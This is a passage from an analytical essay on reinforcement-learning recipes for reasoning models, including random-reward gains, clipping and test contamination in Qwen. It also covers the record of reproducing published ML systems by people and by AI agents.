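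He and colleagues also tried adding two standard tricks to the plain recipe. After about 2,000 steps, the results on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question American competition, began to diverge. The plain recipe reached 55%, compared with 50% when they added a penalty for very long answers and 45% when they added both the penalty and a more lenient checker. The penalty reduced the entropy of the model's token choices, a measure of their variety, to 0.5–0.6, compared with 1.2–1.4 in the plain run. They conclude that the model settled on short answers before it had explored enough.

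The result for the lenient checker is surprising because it was meant to correct a fault in the simple one, which sometimes marks right answers wrong when they appear in an unexpected form. He et al. suggest that a strict checker gives more varied scores or forces the model to be more precise, but they tested neither idea. They also never tried the lenient checker without the length penalty, so it may hurt only a model that has already stopped exploring.

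The recipe is only relatively plain. It keeps clip higher, which He and colleagues count as part of the baseline, and they didn't test what happens without it. Liu and colleagues' finding that the higher limit helps tuned models suggests that it was worth keeping. The starting model had also learned from a much larger one, so some of the complexity may have come in during that earlier training. He and colleagues showed that certain tricks are unnecessary for two small models on mathematics, but they say they can't tell whether the settings, the data, the checker or some combination made the recipe work.

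### Removing parts of GRPO

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues removed parts of GRPO in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (March 2026). They trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems, with each model generating eight answers per problem. A right answer earned 1 point, and following the required format earned 0.1. These are the average scores on five English mathematics tests.

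| Version | Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Llama, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| Without clip and ratio | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| Positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| Best answer only (RAFT) | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| Raw rewards (REINFORCE) | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

(The paper gives 13.4 for the untrained Llama model, but its five scores average 17.2.)

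Removing the clip and the ratio did no harm. The simpler version beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons, including tests in Chinese and science, lost nine and tied one. This is weak evidence that the simpler version is better, because if the two were equally good and the comparisons were independent, one or the other would win at least 17 of the 26 decided comparisons about 17% of the time. The result also may not hold for recipes that make many updates per batch, since clipping takes effect more often in those.

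The other simplifications failed to varying degrees. One keeps only positive advantages, so the model learns only from its better answers. Another is RAFT, an older method that trains on the best answer in each group. With either one, the smallest model collapsed within 20 steps and then wrote minimal answers that received almost no reward. The larger models completed training but did worse than with GRPO.

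Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential. They also conclude that estimating an advantage is crucial, because training on raw rewards was also unstable. Their experiments can't separate these two claims. No reward in this setup is below zero, so without subtracting the mean, training never directly lowers the probability of a wrong answer. All three failed versions therefore lack negative feedback, and that alone might explain why they failed.

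The format reward may have added to the problem. Suppose a group has no right answers, and one answer gets 0.1 for following the format while the others get nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward, so that answer's advantage is +2.65, the same as if it had been the only right answer. Full GRPO can correct this later, when a well-formatted wrong answer shares a group with a right one and gets a negative advantage. With positive advantages only, the wrong answer gets zero instead, so training doesn't correct the behavior.

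### Coin flips instead of scores

These studies changed how a recipe uses the reward, whereas Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the reward itself in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba specialised in mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points |
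|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The gain from incorrect rewards is understandable, because the wrong answers were ones the model had often given. Many were close to the truth, and matching one still takes mostly sound reasoning. The gain from random rewards is harder to explain, since a coin flip contains no information about the answer. Changing the probability of a reward to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also led to gains of 15 to 20 points. With a probability of zero, nothing changed, as the formula requires.

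In GRPO, random rewards push right answers down as much as up on average, so the fact that most of the rewarded answers happen to be right can't explain why random rewards work. If six of eight answers are right and four of the eight are rewarded at random, then on average three right answers get an advantage of +1 and the other three get −1.

Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models improved little or got worse with random or incorrect rewards. OLMo improved significantly only with correct rewards. The effect of random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B therefore depended on something already in that model.

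### Habits that clipping may amplify

Shao and colleagues looked for a useful habit in the untrained model and found that it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It had no way to run the code, so it made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (One table gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) After training with random rewards, 95.6% of answers contained code.

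They tested this by changing the model's use of Python. When they forced it to begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, accuracy rose by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of an instruction-tuned Llama model with eight billion weights by 21.6 points. Training with a reward for writing the word "python" also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they instead restricted rewards to answers without Python, the gain from format rewards disappeared, but the gain on MATH-500 from incorrect rewards remained, so other habits must matter too.

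Code seems to explain only part of the gain from random rewards. If every answer had contained code and been right 60.9% of the time, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half of that gain. Shao and colleagues present code as a case study rather than a complete explanation.

They still needed to explain how random rewards could strengthen a model's existing habits, and proposed that the clip is responsible. With random rewards, a token's advantage is as likely to be positive as negative. While the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the pushes up and down cancel on average. Below 0.8, the clip blocks further pushes down but allows pushes up, so the probability tends to recover. Above 1.2, it does the reverse. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the two effects roughly balance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*,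 consider a token at 0.85, which would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit. No probability can exceed 1, so the clip sometimes pushes this token up but never down. The same is true of any token above 1/1.2, or about 83%, so over many batches likely choices become still more likely.

If this account is right, random rewards should stop working without the clip. Shao and colleagues disabled it in three ways, by switching it off in the code and by changing either of two batch sizes so that each batch of answers led to only one update. Random rewards added about 21 points with the clip, but produced no reliable gain in 650 steps without it. However, they also report that runs without the clip varied greatly between seeds, and that some reached high accuracy by chance. So the clip may make the gain more reliable without being its only cause.

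In the June 2025 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism behind the gains from random rewards to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they attributed the gains to the clip. They also added in the revision that these gains may not reflect any real improvement in ability.

Some researchers also doubt that the clip could move a score by 20 points, because it rarely acts. In Liu and colleagues' base models, it affected only about 0.3% of tokens, though those were different models trained with ordinary rewards, so the figure may not apply here.

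### Memorized test questions

Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had been trained on the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had it continue the text. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, slightly more than it scored on the complete ones in Shao and colleagues' setup. In one case, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", a related Qwen model supplied the missing condition and then the answer. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems word for word.

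This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that test questions had got into the training data. It doesn't show that contamination caused the gain from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each with five or ten steps of calculation. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, it improved slightly and unreliably on the five-step problems, and the improvement faded on the ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly ruined its performance.

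Wu and colleagues say this rules out the idea that a strong model can benefit from random rewards without having seen the test. That goes too far, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than their novelty. They are long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333, and a model that needs only to work through an expression may have no better habit to switch to. The correct reward was different as well. A model almost never gets every digit right, so Wu and colleagues gave partial credit:

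reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

If the right answer is 100 and the model writes 100.5, it earns a reward of about 0.75. This was a sensible choice, but the correct reward therefore carried more information than in the original experiment.

The AIME provides a fairer comparison, since each year's contest has the same format. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 contest and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 contest, correct rewards clearly did best, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. We would expect this pattern if the 2024 problems had contaminated the training data. However, each contest has only 30 questions, so 10.2 points is about three questions and 4.5 points is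 between one and two.

Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which is evidence that it wasn't simply recalling answers. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story. The model may have memorized how to solve certain types of problem, along with some of the problems themselves.

Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues think clipping brings out memorized answers because the model already gives the tokens in those answers a high probability. They think random rewards strengthen memory, whereas Shao and colleagues think they strengthen a way of reasoning. This distinction may matter little for a model that learned its code from published solutions to the test problems.

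### The starting model and its prompt

Some of the gain comes from how researchers measured the starting point. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, badly hurts the performance of the base model, which had never been tuned to use it. Without the template, the untrained model already did about as well as it did after training with random rewards. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model getting used to the template. An instruction-tuned version of the same model, which already knew the template, hardly gained from reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues also found that the untrained model was sensitive to the prompt, since adding irrelevant placeholder text could raise its accuracy considerably.

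Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several papers on reinforcement learning, including Shao and colleagues', for comparing their results with starting scores that are too low. They argue that training should at least improve a model's scores more than putting a few worked examples in the prompt does. This objection reduces the improvement that needs explaining, but it doesn't explain how random rewards change a model.

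Others put more weight on the general strength of the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, describes the case for this view: the bias from clipping seems too small to act as a signal, and random rewards have also produced gains outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) makes the related suggestion that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the entropy of the model's choices. If training makes those choices less varied, a model will improve if it usually prefers the right answer and get worse if it usually prefers a wrong one. For example, a model that answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts would always be right if it gave only its most common answer, while a model that gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time would always be wrong if it did the same.

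*Exploration vs Exploitation* also argues that its training questions were not in Qwen's training data, but the worry about MATH-500 concerns the test questions. The paper points out that Qwen's own technical report acknowledged possible contamination, because the training and test parts of the MATH collection are so similar.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) makes it harder to treat the effect as peculiar to Qwen. In the study, OLMo-2 was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the strings. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. When two versions of OLMo-2 were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other. The study concludes that the starting model and the prompt determine what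 random rewards can bring out.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 2025 finding that Llama and OLMo hardly benefit. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models, which seems right. A low starting score and contamination probably account for much of the gain on MATH-500, but neither explains why random updates move a model in a useful direction. Clipping is the most precise explanation proposed for that, but its main test gave noisy results.

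### A gain without its supposed cause

Suppose a team follows a published recipe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but a bug makes the checker mark answers right or wrong by coin flip. Based on Shao and colleagues' figures, the model's MATH-500 score would still rise from 49.4% to about 71%, compared with 78.5% with a working checker. The team could reasonably think it had reproduced the result. It would probably say the model improved because training rewarded correct answers, which would be false for this run.

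New methods can mislead their inventors in the same way. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods on ten models. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer on the test questions, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did nothing for other families. By then, Qwen models were the usual starting point for open work on reasoning, including several rebuilds of DeepSeek-R1. Many conclusions about what makes such training work were therefore based on the family where almost any reward seemed to work.

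The studies of tricks have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues used only Qwen3 models and included MATH-500 among their six tests. Wu and colleagues found signs of memorization in Qwen3 similar to those in Qwen2.5. A trick that looks better on such a test may only bring out memorized material more quickly.

A random-reward run can serve as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. Shao and colleagues recommend comparing new methods with random and format rewards, and testing them on several model families. In their experiment, correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score 29.1 points above that of the model before reinforcement learning, but only 7.7 points above the score with random rewards. The 7.7-point gap doesn't exactly measure the effect of correctness, because the two kinds of reward change the model in different ways. The share of answers containing code stayed high with random rewards,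 but with correct rewards it rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

He and colleagues didn't run such a control for their plain recipe, but four of their nine tests are contests from 2025, which took place after DeepSeek released the starting model. On these four, the average score rose by about 15 points. Memorized questions can't easily explain that, although a better fit to the prompt or a stronger habit still could. Checking would take another run on the same scale, about 15 days on 32 GPUs.

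## The record of rebuilding published systems

Whether people routinely rebuild deep learning systems without a correct explanation of why the systems work depends on how often rebuilds succeed and what the successful builders understand. Several groups have counted successful rebuilds, but hardly anyone has measured the builders' understanding, so the evidence on that comes mostly from the histories of particular systems.

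### One implementer and 255 papers

Edward Raff kept notes on the papers he tried to implement while writing a machine learning library. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) uses these notes to study 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Raff wrote all the code himself and left out any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded in reproducing it. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some leeway. For example, a 300-fold speed-up was close enough to a claimed 700-fold one.

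He reproduced 162 of the 255 papers, or 63.5%. Ten of the 26 features he recorded were significantly related to success, including these three.

| Feature of the paper | Reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters specified | 138 of 192 | 72% |
| Hyperparameters not specified | 21 of 55 | 38% |
| Pseudocode almost as detailed as real code | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| No pseudocode | 58 of 79 | 73% |
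| Only a terse list of steps | 23 of 57 | 40% |
| Empirical | 66 of 80 | 83% |
| Theory with practical detail | 65 of 91 | 71% |
| Theory only | 31 of 84 | 37% |

The first two features concern the details of the recipe, and the third is the closest thing in the data to a measure of explanation. Raff classed a paper as theory if it had formal proofs, or gave mathematical reasons for its design or for the failure of earlier methods. If it also dealt thoroughly with practical matters, such as settings or ablations, he classed it as balanced, and he classed all other papers as empirical.

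Papers that offered reasons without practical detail were therefore the hardest to rebuild. Topic could explain some of this, because deep learning papers were reproduced unusually often and may have been mostly empirical. But even if all 28 deep learning papers were empirical, Raff would still have reproduced 39 of the other 52 empirical papers, or 75%, which is twice the rate for theory papers. The gap between empirical and balanced papers is smaller, and one that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The data therefore show that explanations are no substitute for the settings, but not that explanations make a paper harder to rebuild.

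The strongest predictor of success was readability, which Raff defined as the number of times he had to read a paper before he thought his implementation was complete. He reproduced all 45 papers that took one reading, but only 14 of the 75 that took six or more. The relationship is nearly circular, because someone who is struggling to reproduce a paper will reread it.

Raff didn't record why each attempt failed, but from memory he lists unclear notation, missing steps, gradients left for the reader to derive, and missing hyperparameters or other small details that mattered a lot. These are all gaps in the description rather than failures to understand why the method works, although someone who understood the method might have filled some of them.

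For 50 papers, he also emailed the authors, often to ask about such gaps. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers for which an author replied, and 1 of the 24 for which nobody did. The replies may have supplied the missing details, but authors who were confident in their results may also have been more willing to answer.

Raff reproduced 27 of the 28 deep learning papers he tried. However, those papers date from 2017 or earlier, and he was a single experienced programmer who chose papers that interested him. He also failed on all ten papers, on any topic, that needed a cluster of computers. At most one of those ten was about deep learning, since he failed on only one deep learning paper. His deep learning results therefore cover networks that train on modest hardware and provide almost no evidence about large language models.

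### Conferences and courses

In 2019 NeurIPS set up a reproducibility programme that encouraged authors to release code, required them to fill in a checklist, and invited outsiders to reproduce accepted papers. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half the year before to about 74%. The checklist items they discuss cover what researchers did and how they measured it, but not why the method works.

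Participants took on 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted, and many did so as a course project. Pineau and colleagues give no success rate for the 84 reviewed reports because they found that most studies couldn't be reduced to a single score. Participants may confirm a paper's main claim without reproducing its exact numbers, or match the numbers on only one dataset.

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) did attempt such a count for the 2022 edition of the challenge. Of the 44 papers, 28 came with both code and data. Participants fully reproduced 18 of these and partly reproduced the other ten. Siegel and colleagues were strict enough to count one paper as a failure because its best accuracy differed significantly in the reproduction, although its hypothesis held up. But for many of the successes, participants had to repair errors or replace outdated software. In six cases,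 they could not fully reproduce the results even after corresponding with the authors.

The success rate of 64% happens to match Raff's, but it measures something different, because participants in the challenge had the original code and Raff rebuilt everything. Siegel and colleagues list Raff's study among those that had code and data available, which obscures this difference. They also report 82 failures for it, while Raff counted 93.

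Students at Delft University of Technology had less success. *ReproducedPapers.org* (Yildiz, Hung and colleagues, 2020) describes a deep learning course in which groups of two to four students spent about 13 hours a week for eight weeks reproducing a paper. The staff checked that the data was available and the computing demands were reasonable. Some groups wrote everything from scratch, while others used existing code. The course's public repository held 57 reproductions of 24 papers, and contributors reported that about 40% succeeded and about 40% failed.

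If following instructions were enough to rebuild a deep learning system, these students should have done about as well as Raff. His general skill and patience probably made much of the difference, as his longest successful attempt spanned four and a half years. A builder can be skilled at, say, finding bugs in a training loop without knowing why any particular recipe works.

### BERT and RoBERTa

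These counts include very few language models. Pineau and colleagues mention that others reproduced Google's BERT within months of its release, although it needed far more computing power than most researchers have. The best-known of these reproductions also corrected the original.

Jacob Devlin and others at Google released BERT in October 2018 with a paper, code and trained weights. They trained it on two objectives together. In the first, the model fills in hidden tokens, which make up 15% of the text. In the second, called next-sentence prediction, it predicts whether the second of two pieces of text actually followed the first. They reasoned that tasks such as question answering depend on how two sentences relate, which the first objective does not teach directly. In their ablation, removing next-sentence prediction lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 84.9% on a test of matching questions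 to answers, and by half a point on a test of whether one sentence follows logically from another.

In 2019 a team from Facebook and the University of Washington rewrote BERT's training in its own software and varied the recipe one part at a time, calling the final version RoBERTa. The BERT paper had given a plausible explanation for why next-sentence prediction helped, and an ablation to support it. But when the team dropped next-sentence prediction and filled each input with continuous text, accuracy on the logical test rose from 84.0% to 84.7%, and most other scores rose slightly or stayed the same.

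The team suggested that Google had removed the objective but kept feeding the model pairs of text segments, an input format that made little sense without it. If so, the ablation measured the effect of removing only one of two parts designed to work together. This is only a guess about how Google ran its experiment, but it is consistent with the general problem that an ablation's result depends on the other settings.

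Most of RoBERTa's improvement came from larger batches, more text and longer training. Using about the same data as BERT but much larger batches and more passes through the data, the larger RoBERTa model scored 89.0% on the logical test, compared with 86.6% for BERT. With ten times as much text and five times as many steps, it reached 90.2%. The team concluded that Google had stopped training BERT far too early. The team also had to retune some settings. Training was very sensitive to Adam's ε, and lowering β2 to 0.98 made it more stable with large batches.

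The RoBERTa team mainly claimed to know which choices mattered and by how much. It did not explain why hiding tokens teaches a network so much about language, and it kept the practice of hiding 15% of them without testing that rate. Three years later, after many people had copied the 15% rate, Alexander Wettig and others found that hiding 40% worked better for large models of this kind.

### GPT-2

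OpenAI published less about GPT-2. In February 2019 it released a paper and the smallest of four models, but withheld the others, the training data and the training code because it was worried about misuse. The paper states that the researchers tuned each model's learning rate by hand, but does not give the values. It is more specific about the data, which came from web pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three points.

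Raff mentions that attempts to reproduce GPT-2 were still under way when he was writing. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a model the same size as the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights. They had collected their own text from Reddit links and adapted the code of a similar model called Grover. The cloud computing cost about $50,000. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most datasets. They described themselves as two master's students with no previous experience in language modelling, and offered this as evidence that others could do the same. OpenAI released its own full model that November.

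This comes close to the case the claim describes. The two students said nothing about why the recipe works, and they argued that nobody needed to know much to follow it. But they had help from Grover's code, which presumably supplied many details missing from the GPT-2 paper.

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the same model in a day on one machine with eight GPUs, for $672. He took the missing optimizer settings from the GPT-3 paper. His smaller version, with 124 million weights, became the starting point for Keller Jordan's public contest to reach the same loss in the least time on fixed hardware. The original run took 45 minutes, and by 2025 contestants had cut that to less than three minutes.

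They got there by replacing much of the recipe, including the way GPT-2 represents each token's position, the function in its feed-forward layers, and Adam as the optimizer for most of the weights. None of the replaced parts was necessary to reach that loss. The contest also produced Muon, the optimizer that Moonshot AI later adapted to train its very large model Kimi K2. Researchers have offered mathematical reasons for Muon's success, but people adopted it because it outperformed the alternatives.

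### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and a paper describing how it had used GRPO with simple rewards for correct answers and proper format. It did not release the training data or code. Within days, Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to recreate them, and many groups tried to repeat the reinforcement learning on smaller models.

One of the most detailed accounts comes from a group at ByteDance and Tsinghua University that developed DAPO, the recipe discussed in the previous section. The group started with ordinary GRPO and Qwen2.5-32B, a model DeepSeek had also used. Its first attempt scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported. The group accused DeepSeek of hiding key details, then worked out replacements, adding one change at a time.

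| Recipe | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers that were cut off for length | 36 |
| + higher upper clip | 38 |
| + penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| + average the loss per token | 42 |
| + skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

A rebuild can succeed without all five changes in this table. In the same month, the company StepFun scored slightly above DeepSeek's 47% from the same starting model, using plain PPO, a correctness reward and no penalty for drifting from the original model. It reported using a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek. Later simplified recipes, such as the one by He and colleagues, dropped several of the DAPO changes. The length penalty that added three points in this table lowered the score when He and colleagues tested it on a smaller model.

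DeepSeek's paper also described an "aha moment" in which the model learned, through reinforcement learning alone, to stop and reconsider its work, and it presented the growing length of the answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. In March 2025 Zichen Liu and others found that DeepSeek's base model already reconsidered its answers before any reinforcement learning. They also traced part of the growth in length to the way GRPO averages over each answer, which reduces the penalty for long wrong answers. By then, several groups had already rebuilt the method on smaller models, and their results did not depend on whether they believed DeepSeek's explanation.

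These rebuilds may prove less than they appear to, because most used Qwen models, which can improve on familiar tests even when the rewards are random.

### Progress without a theory

In "Data Science at the Singularity" (2024), the statistician David Donoho offers an explanation for why this way of working succeeds so often. He attributes machine learning's recent rapid progress to what he calls frictionless reproducibility, in which researchers share their data, share code that others can run immediately, and compete on tasks with an agreed score. Anyone can then download the best current system, change something, and quickly find out whether the score improves.

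Recht took up the idea in a companion essay, "The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility". The idea suits his position in the alchemy dispute. People who disagree about why a method works can still agree that it scored higher, which gives a reason to expect progress from well-run tests even when theory has little to offer.

The GPT-2 contest is an unusually pure example, with fixed data, public code and a single number to beat. Plant breeders improved crops in much the same way for thousands of years, keeping seed from the best plants without knowing any genetics.

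In 2019 Recht and others tested whether years of competition on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had produced systems that only do well on those tests. They built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. On these two datasets, then, the models that scored higher were generally better, even though the original scores overstated how good they were. Language model tests can't be trusted to the same degree, as the memorized questions in MATH-500 show.

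Chris Drummond had raised another objection in 2009, in a paper titled "Replicability is not Reproducibility: Nor is it Good Science". He argued that running the same code again is a weak test, because science learns more from repetitions that change something. Pineau and colleagues add that shared code can spread a mistake to everyone who copies it, which makes writing new code from the description valuable. The RoBERTa team's rewrite of BERT supports them, because only rerunning Google's code would have reproduced Google's result with next-sentence prediction still part of the training.

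Pineau and colleagues also share Lipton and Steinhardt's worry that a better score doesn't show which part of a system produced it. In Donoho's scheme, this hardly matters in the short run, because a useless part added along with a useful one does little harm to the score, but it does matter to the next person who builds on the system and has to decide which parts to keep.

Rebuilding published systems may also be getting harder again. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with public code at five leading conferences had grown for years, but it fell at all five in 2025, and at two of them it had been falling since 2023. They also found that the repositories other projects build on most include large models whose makers publish the weights but not always the training code or data. When those are missing, people can still build on the model but can't rerun its training, and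 anyone who wants to rebuild it is in the same position as the GPT-2 and R1 groups.

### Agents that rebuild papers

Since 2024, researchers have also tested whether AI agents (language models that can run commands and write files) can do this work. The person who asks an agent to reproduce a paper contributes no explanation and need not have read the paper.

CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues built at Princeton, tests whether AI agents can rerun the code from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. At its hardest level, the agent gets a paper's code and a file of instructions. It has to install the right software, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output. In September 2024 the best agent solved 21% of these tasks, and agents often got stuck repeatedly trying to install the same piece of software.

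In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor of the same group declared the benchmark solved, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 78% with the company's own agent software and 42% with the group's. Checking by hand raised the score to 95%, because the automatic grader had rejected valid answers on eight tasks and one task depended on a dataset no longer online. The run cost $87, or about two dollars a paper, according to the group's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that on a corrected version from June 2026, the best agent scored 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%.

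These scores are weak evidence of how reproducible research is in general, because Siegel and colleagues chose only papers whose code they could run themselves, in under 45 minutes and with stable results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this a clear selection bias. It points to another benchmark, REPRO-BENCH, which deliberately includes papers that don't reproduce well, and in which the agent must judge how far the findings hold up.

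Rebuilding is harder for agents than rerunning. In April 2025, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference from scratch, which includes understanding each paper's contribution, writing the code and running the experiments. A grading scheme breaks the work into 8,316 small items, which the papers' authors helped define. The best agent at launch, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%, according to a summary of *PaperBench*. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test* reported that human researchers still did better.

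A partial score of this kind measures something different from Raff's 63.5%. He counted a paper as reproduced only if he had confirmed most of its claims. An agent can earn credit on PaperBench for sensible code that doesn't reproduce the main result.

Newer systems do better, but the figures are hard to compare. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that Paper2Code, a system that writes code from the paper alone, scored roughly 45% on a public benchmark. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) tested more recent agents on PaperBench and put the cost of one full evaluation at about $832, which discourages people from repeating runs to measure how much scores vary.

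The most recent test of rebuilding, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (August 2026), gave each agent one GPU and an hour for each paper, and each agent tried each paper eight times. Claude Opus 4.8 was the strongest of the standard agents, ahead of GPT-5.5, but none came close to solving everything. Papers on language models were the hardest, and papers on classical machine learning and statistics were the easiest. Every agent did worse on more recent papers.

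That last result has at least two possible explanations. New papers may be more complicated or need more than an hour on one GPU. People have also had more time to publish code, tutorials and follow-up work for older papers, all of which may have been in the agent's training data. An agent that rebuilds a well-known method may be drawing on existing work, as Gokaslan and Cohen did with Grover's code, but on a larger scale. Raff had the same advantage with some of the papers he tried to reproduce, since other people had already implemented the more popular algorithms and he could consult lecture notes about them.

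### Missing failures and unmeasured understanding

People who fail to rebuild a system seldom report it. Pineau and colleagues note that a new positive finding is much easier to publish than a refutation, which may take several teams to establish. In a survey of AI researchers by Yildiz and colleagues, more respondents wanted others to reproduce their work than were willing to have their own team reproduce someone else's. Raff withheld the names of the papers he failed to reproduce because he didn't think one person's failure should count against them.

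The famous rebuilds are therefore a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed. We know about Gokaslan and Cohen because their model worked. A few months earlier, a student named Connor Leahy had trained a model of GPT-2's full size that turned out to be weaker than OpenAI's, and he was unusual in writing about it openly. Nobody knows how many others gave up without reporting it. Raff's study has less of this problem because he counted failures too. His success rate may still be a little too high, since he left out any paper whose code he saw before he succeeded, and builders are most tempted to look at the code when they are stuck. Even so, his record for small deep learning systems supports the word "routinely". For large language models, we have only a list of successes and no such count.

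There is even less data on how well builders understand the systems they rebuild. Raff didn't test whether he understood why the methods worked. The Delft survey covered whether reproducing a paper had made students more critical and whether they had enjoyed it, but not whether they could explain the method. The agent benchmarks discussed here grade code and results.

People who successfully rebuild a published system may understand some of how it works. Raff writes in an appendix that he avoided advanced mathematics as a student and came to rely on implementing papers as a "crutch". He says it is the fastest way for him to reach "a functional understanding of a paper". That understanding may be enough to predict what happens when somebody changes the method, or only enough to make the code run. His notes record how often he read each paper, but not what he expected the method to do before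 he ran it.

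## What theory can now predict about training

Some researchers predict what a change to training will do before they try it. On a few questions, they are right often enough to challenge the claim that people build these systems without explanations. The best results concern how curved the loss becomes during training, how the learning rate should change with the model's width, and how far the loss falls as models grow.

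### Training at the limit of stability

The 2/h limit suggests keeping the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness so that every step lowers the loss. *Self-Stabilization* (2022), by Damian and others, describes this limit as a common guide for choosing a learning rate, with 1 divided by the sharpness as a popular value, but adds that the guide doesn't predict how neural networks train.

Cohen and colleagues showed that when a network trains on all its data at every step, the sharpness tends to rise while it is below 2/lr. Once it passes that value, the weights swing across the valley in growing jumps, as the algebra predicts, and the loss rises. On a parabola the run would diverge, but in a network the sharpness stops rising and stays at or just above 2/lr. The loss then fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling over longer stretches.

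In 2020 Jastrzębski and others conjectured, from runs on small batches, that training raises the sharpness for as long as training remains stable. When every step uses all the data, this means the sharpness should rise to 2/lr, where lr is the learning rate. Nobody had derived this prediction from theory, and Jastrzębski and others did not test it. Cohen and colleagues later tested it on many small image networks, a Transformer and three standard image networks, and found that the sharpness did rise to about 2/lr.

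They also changed the learning rate partway through training. They trained one network at a rate of 2/200, or 0.01, until the sharpness levelled off near 200. When they cut the rate to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300. Momentum was a harder test because the formulas for the parabola give a different limit for each variant. At a learning rate of 0.01 and β = 0.9, the limit is 380 for Polyak momentum and about 136 for Nesterov momentum. In runs with several values of β, the sharpness rose to the predicted level and stayed there.

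Training by the textbook rule would be very slow. In one VGG network, the sharpness climbs from about 6 to 2,228 if the steps are tiny. A learning rate below 2/2,228, or about 0.0009, would keep the run stable throughout, but training would take at least 16,622 steps, whereas a run at a rate of 0.16 took 329.

### Why the swings stay bounded

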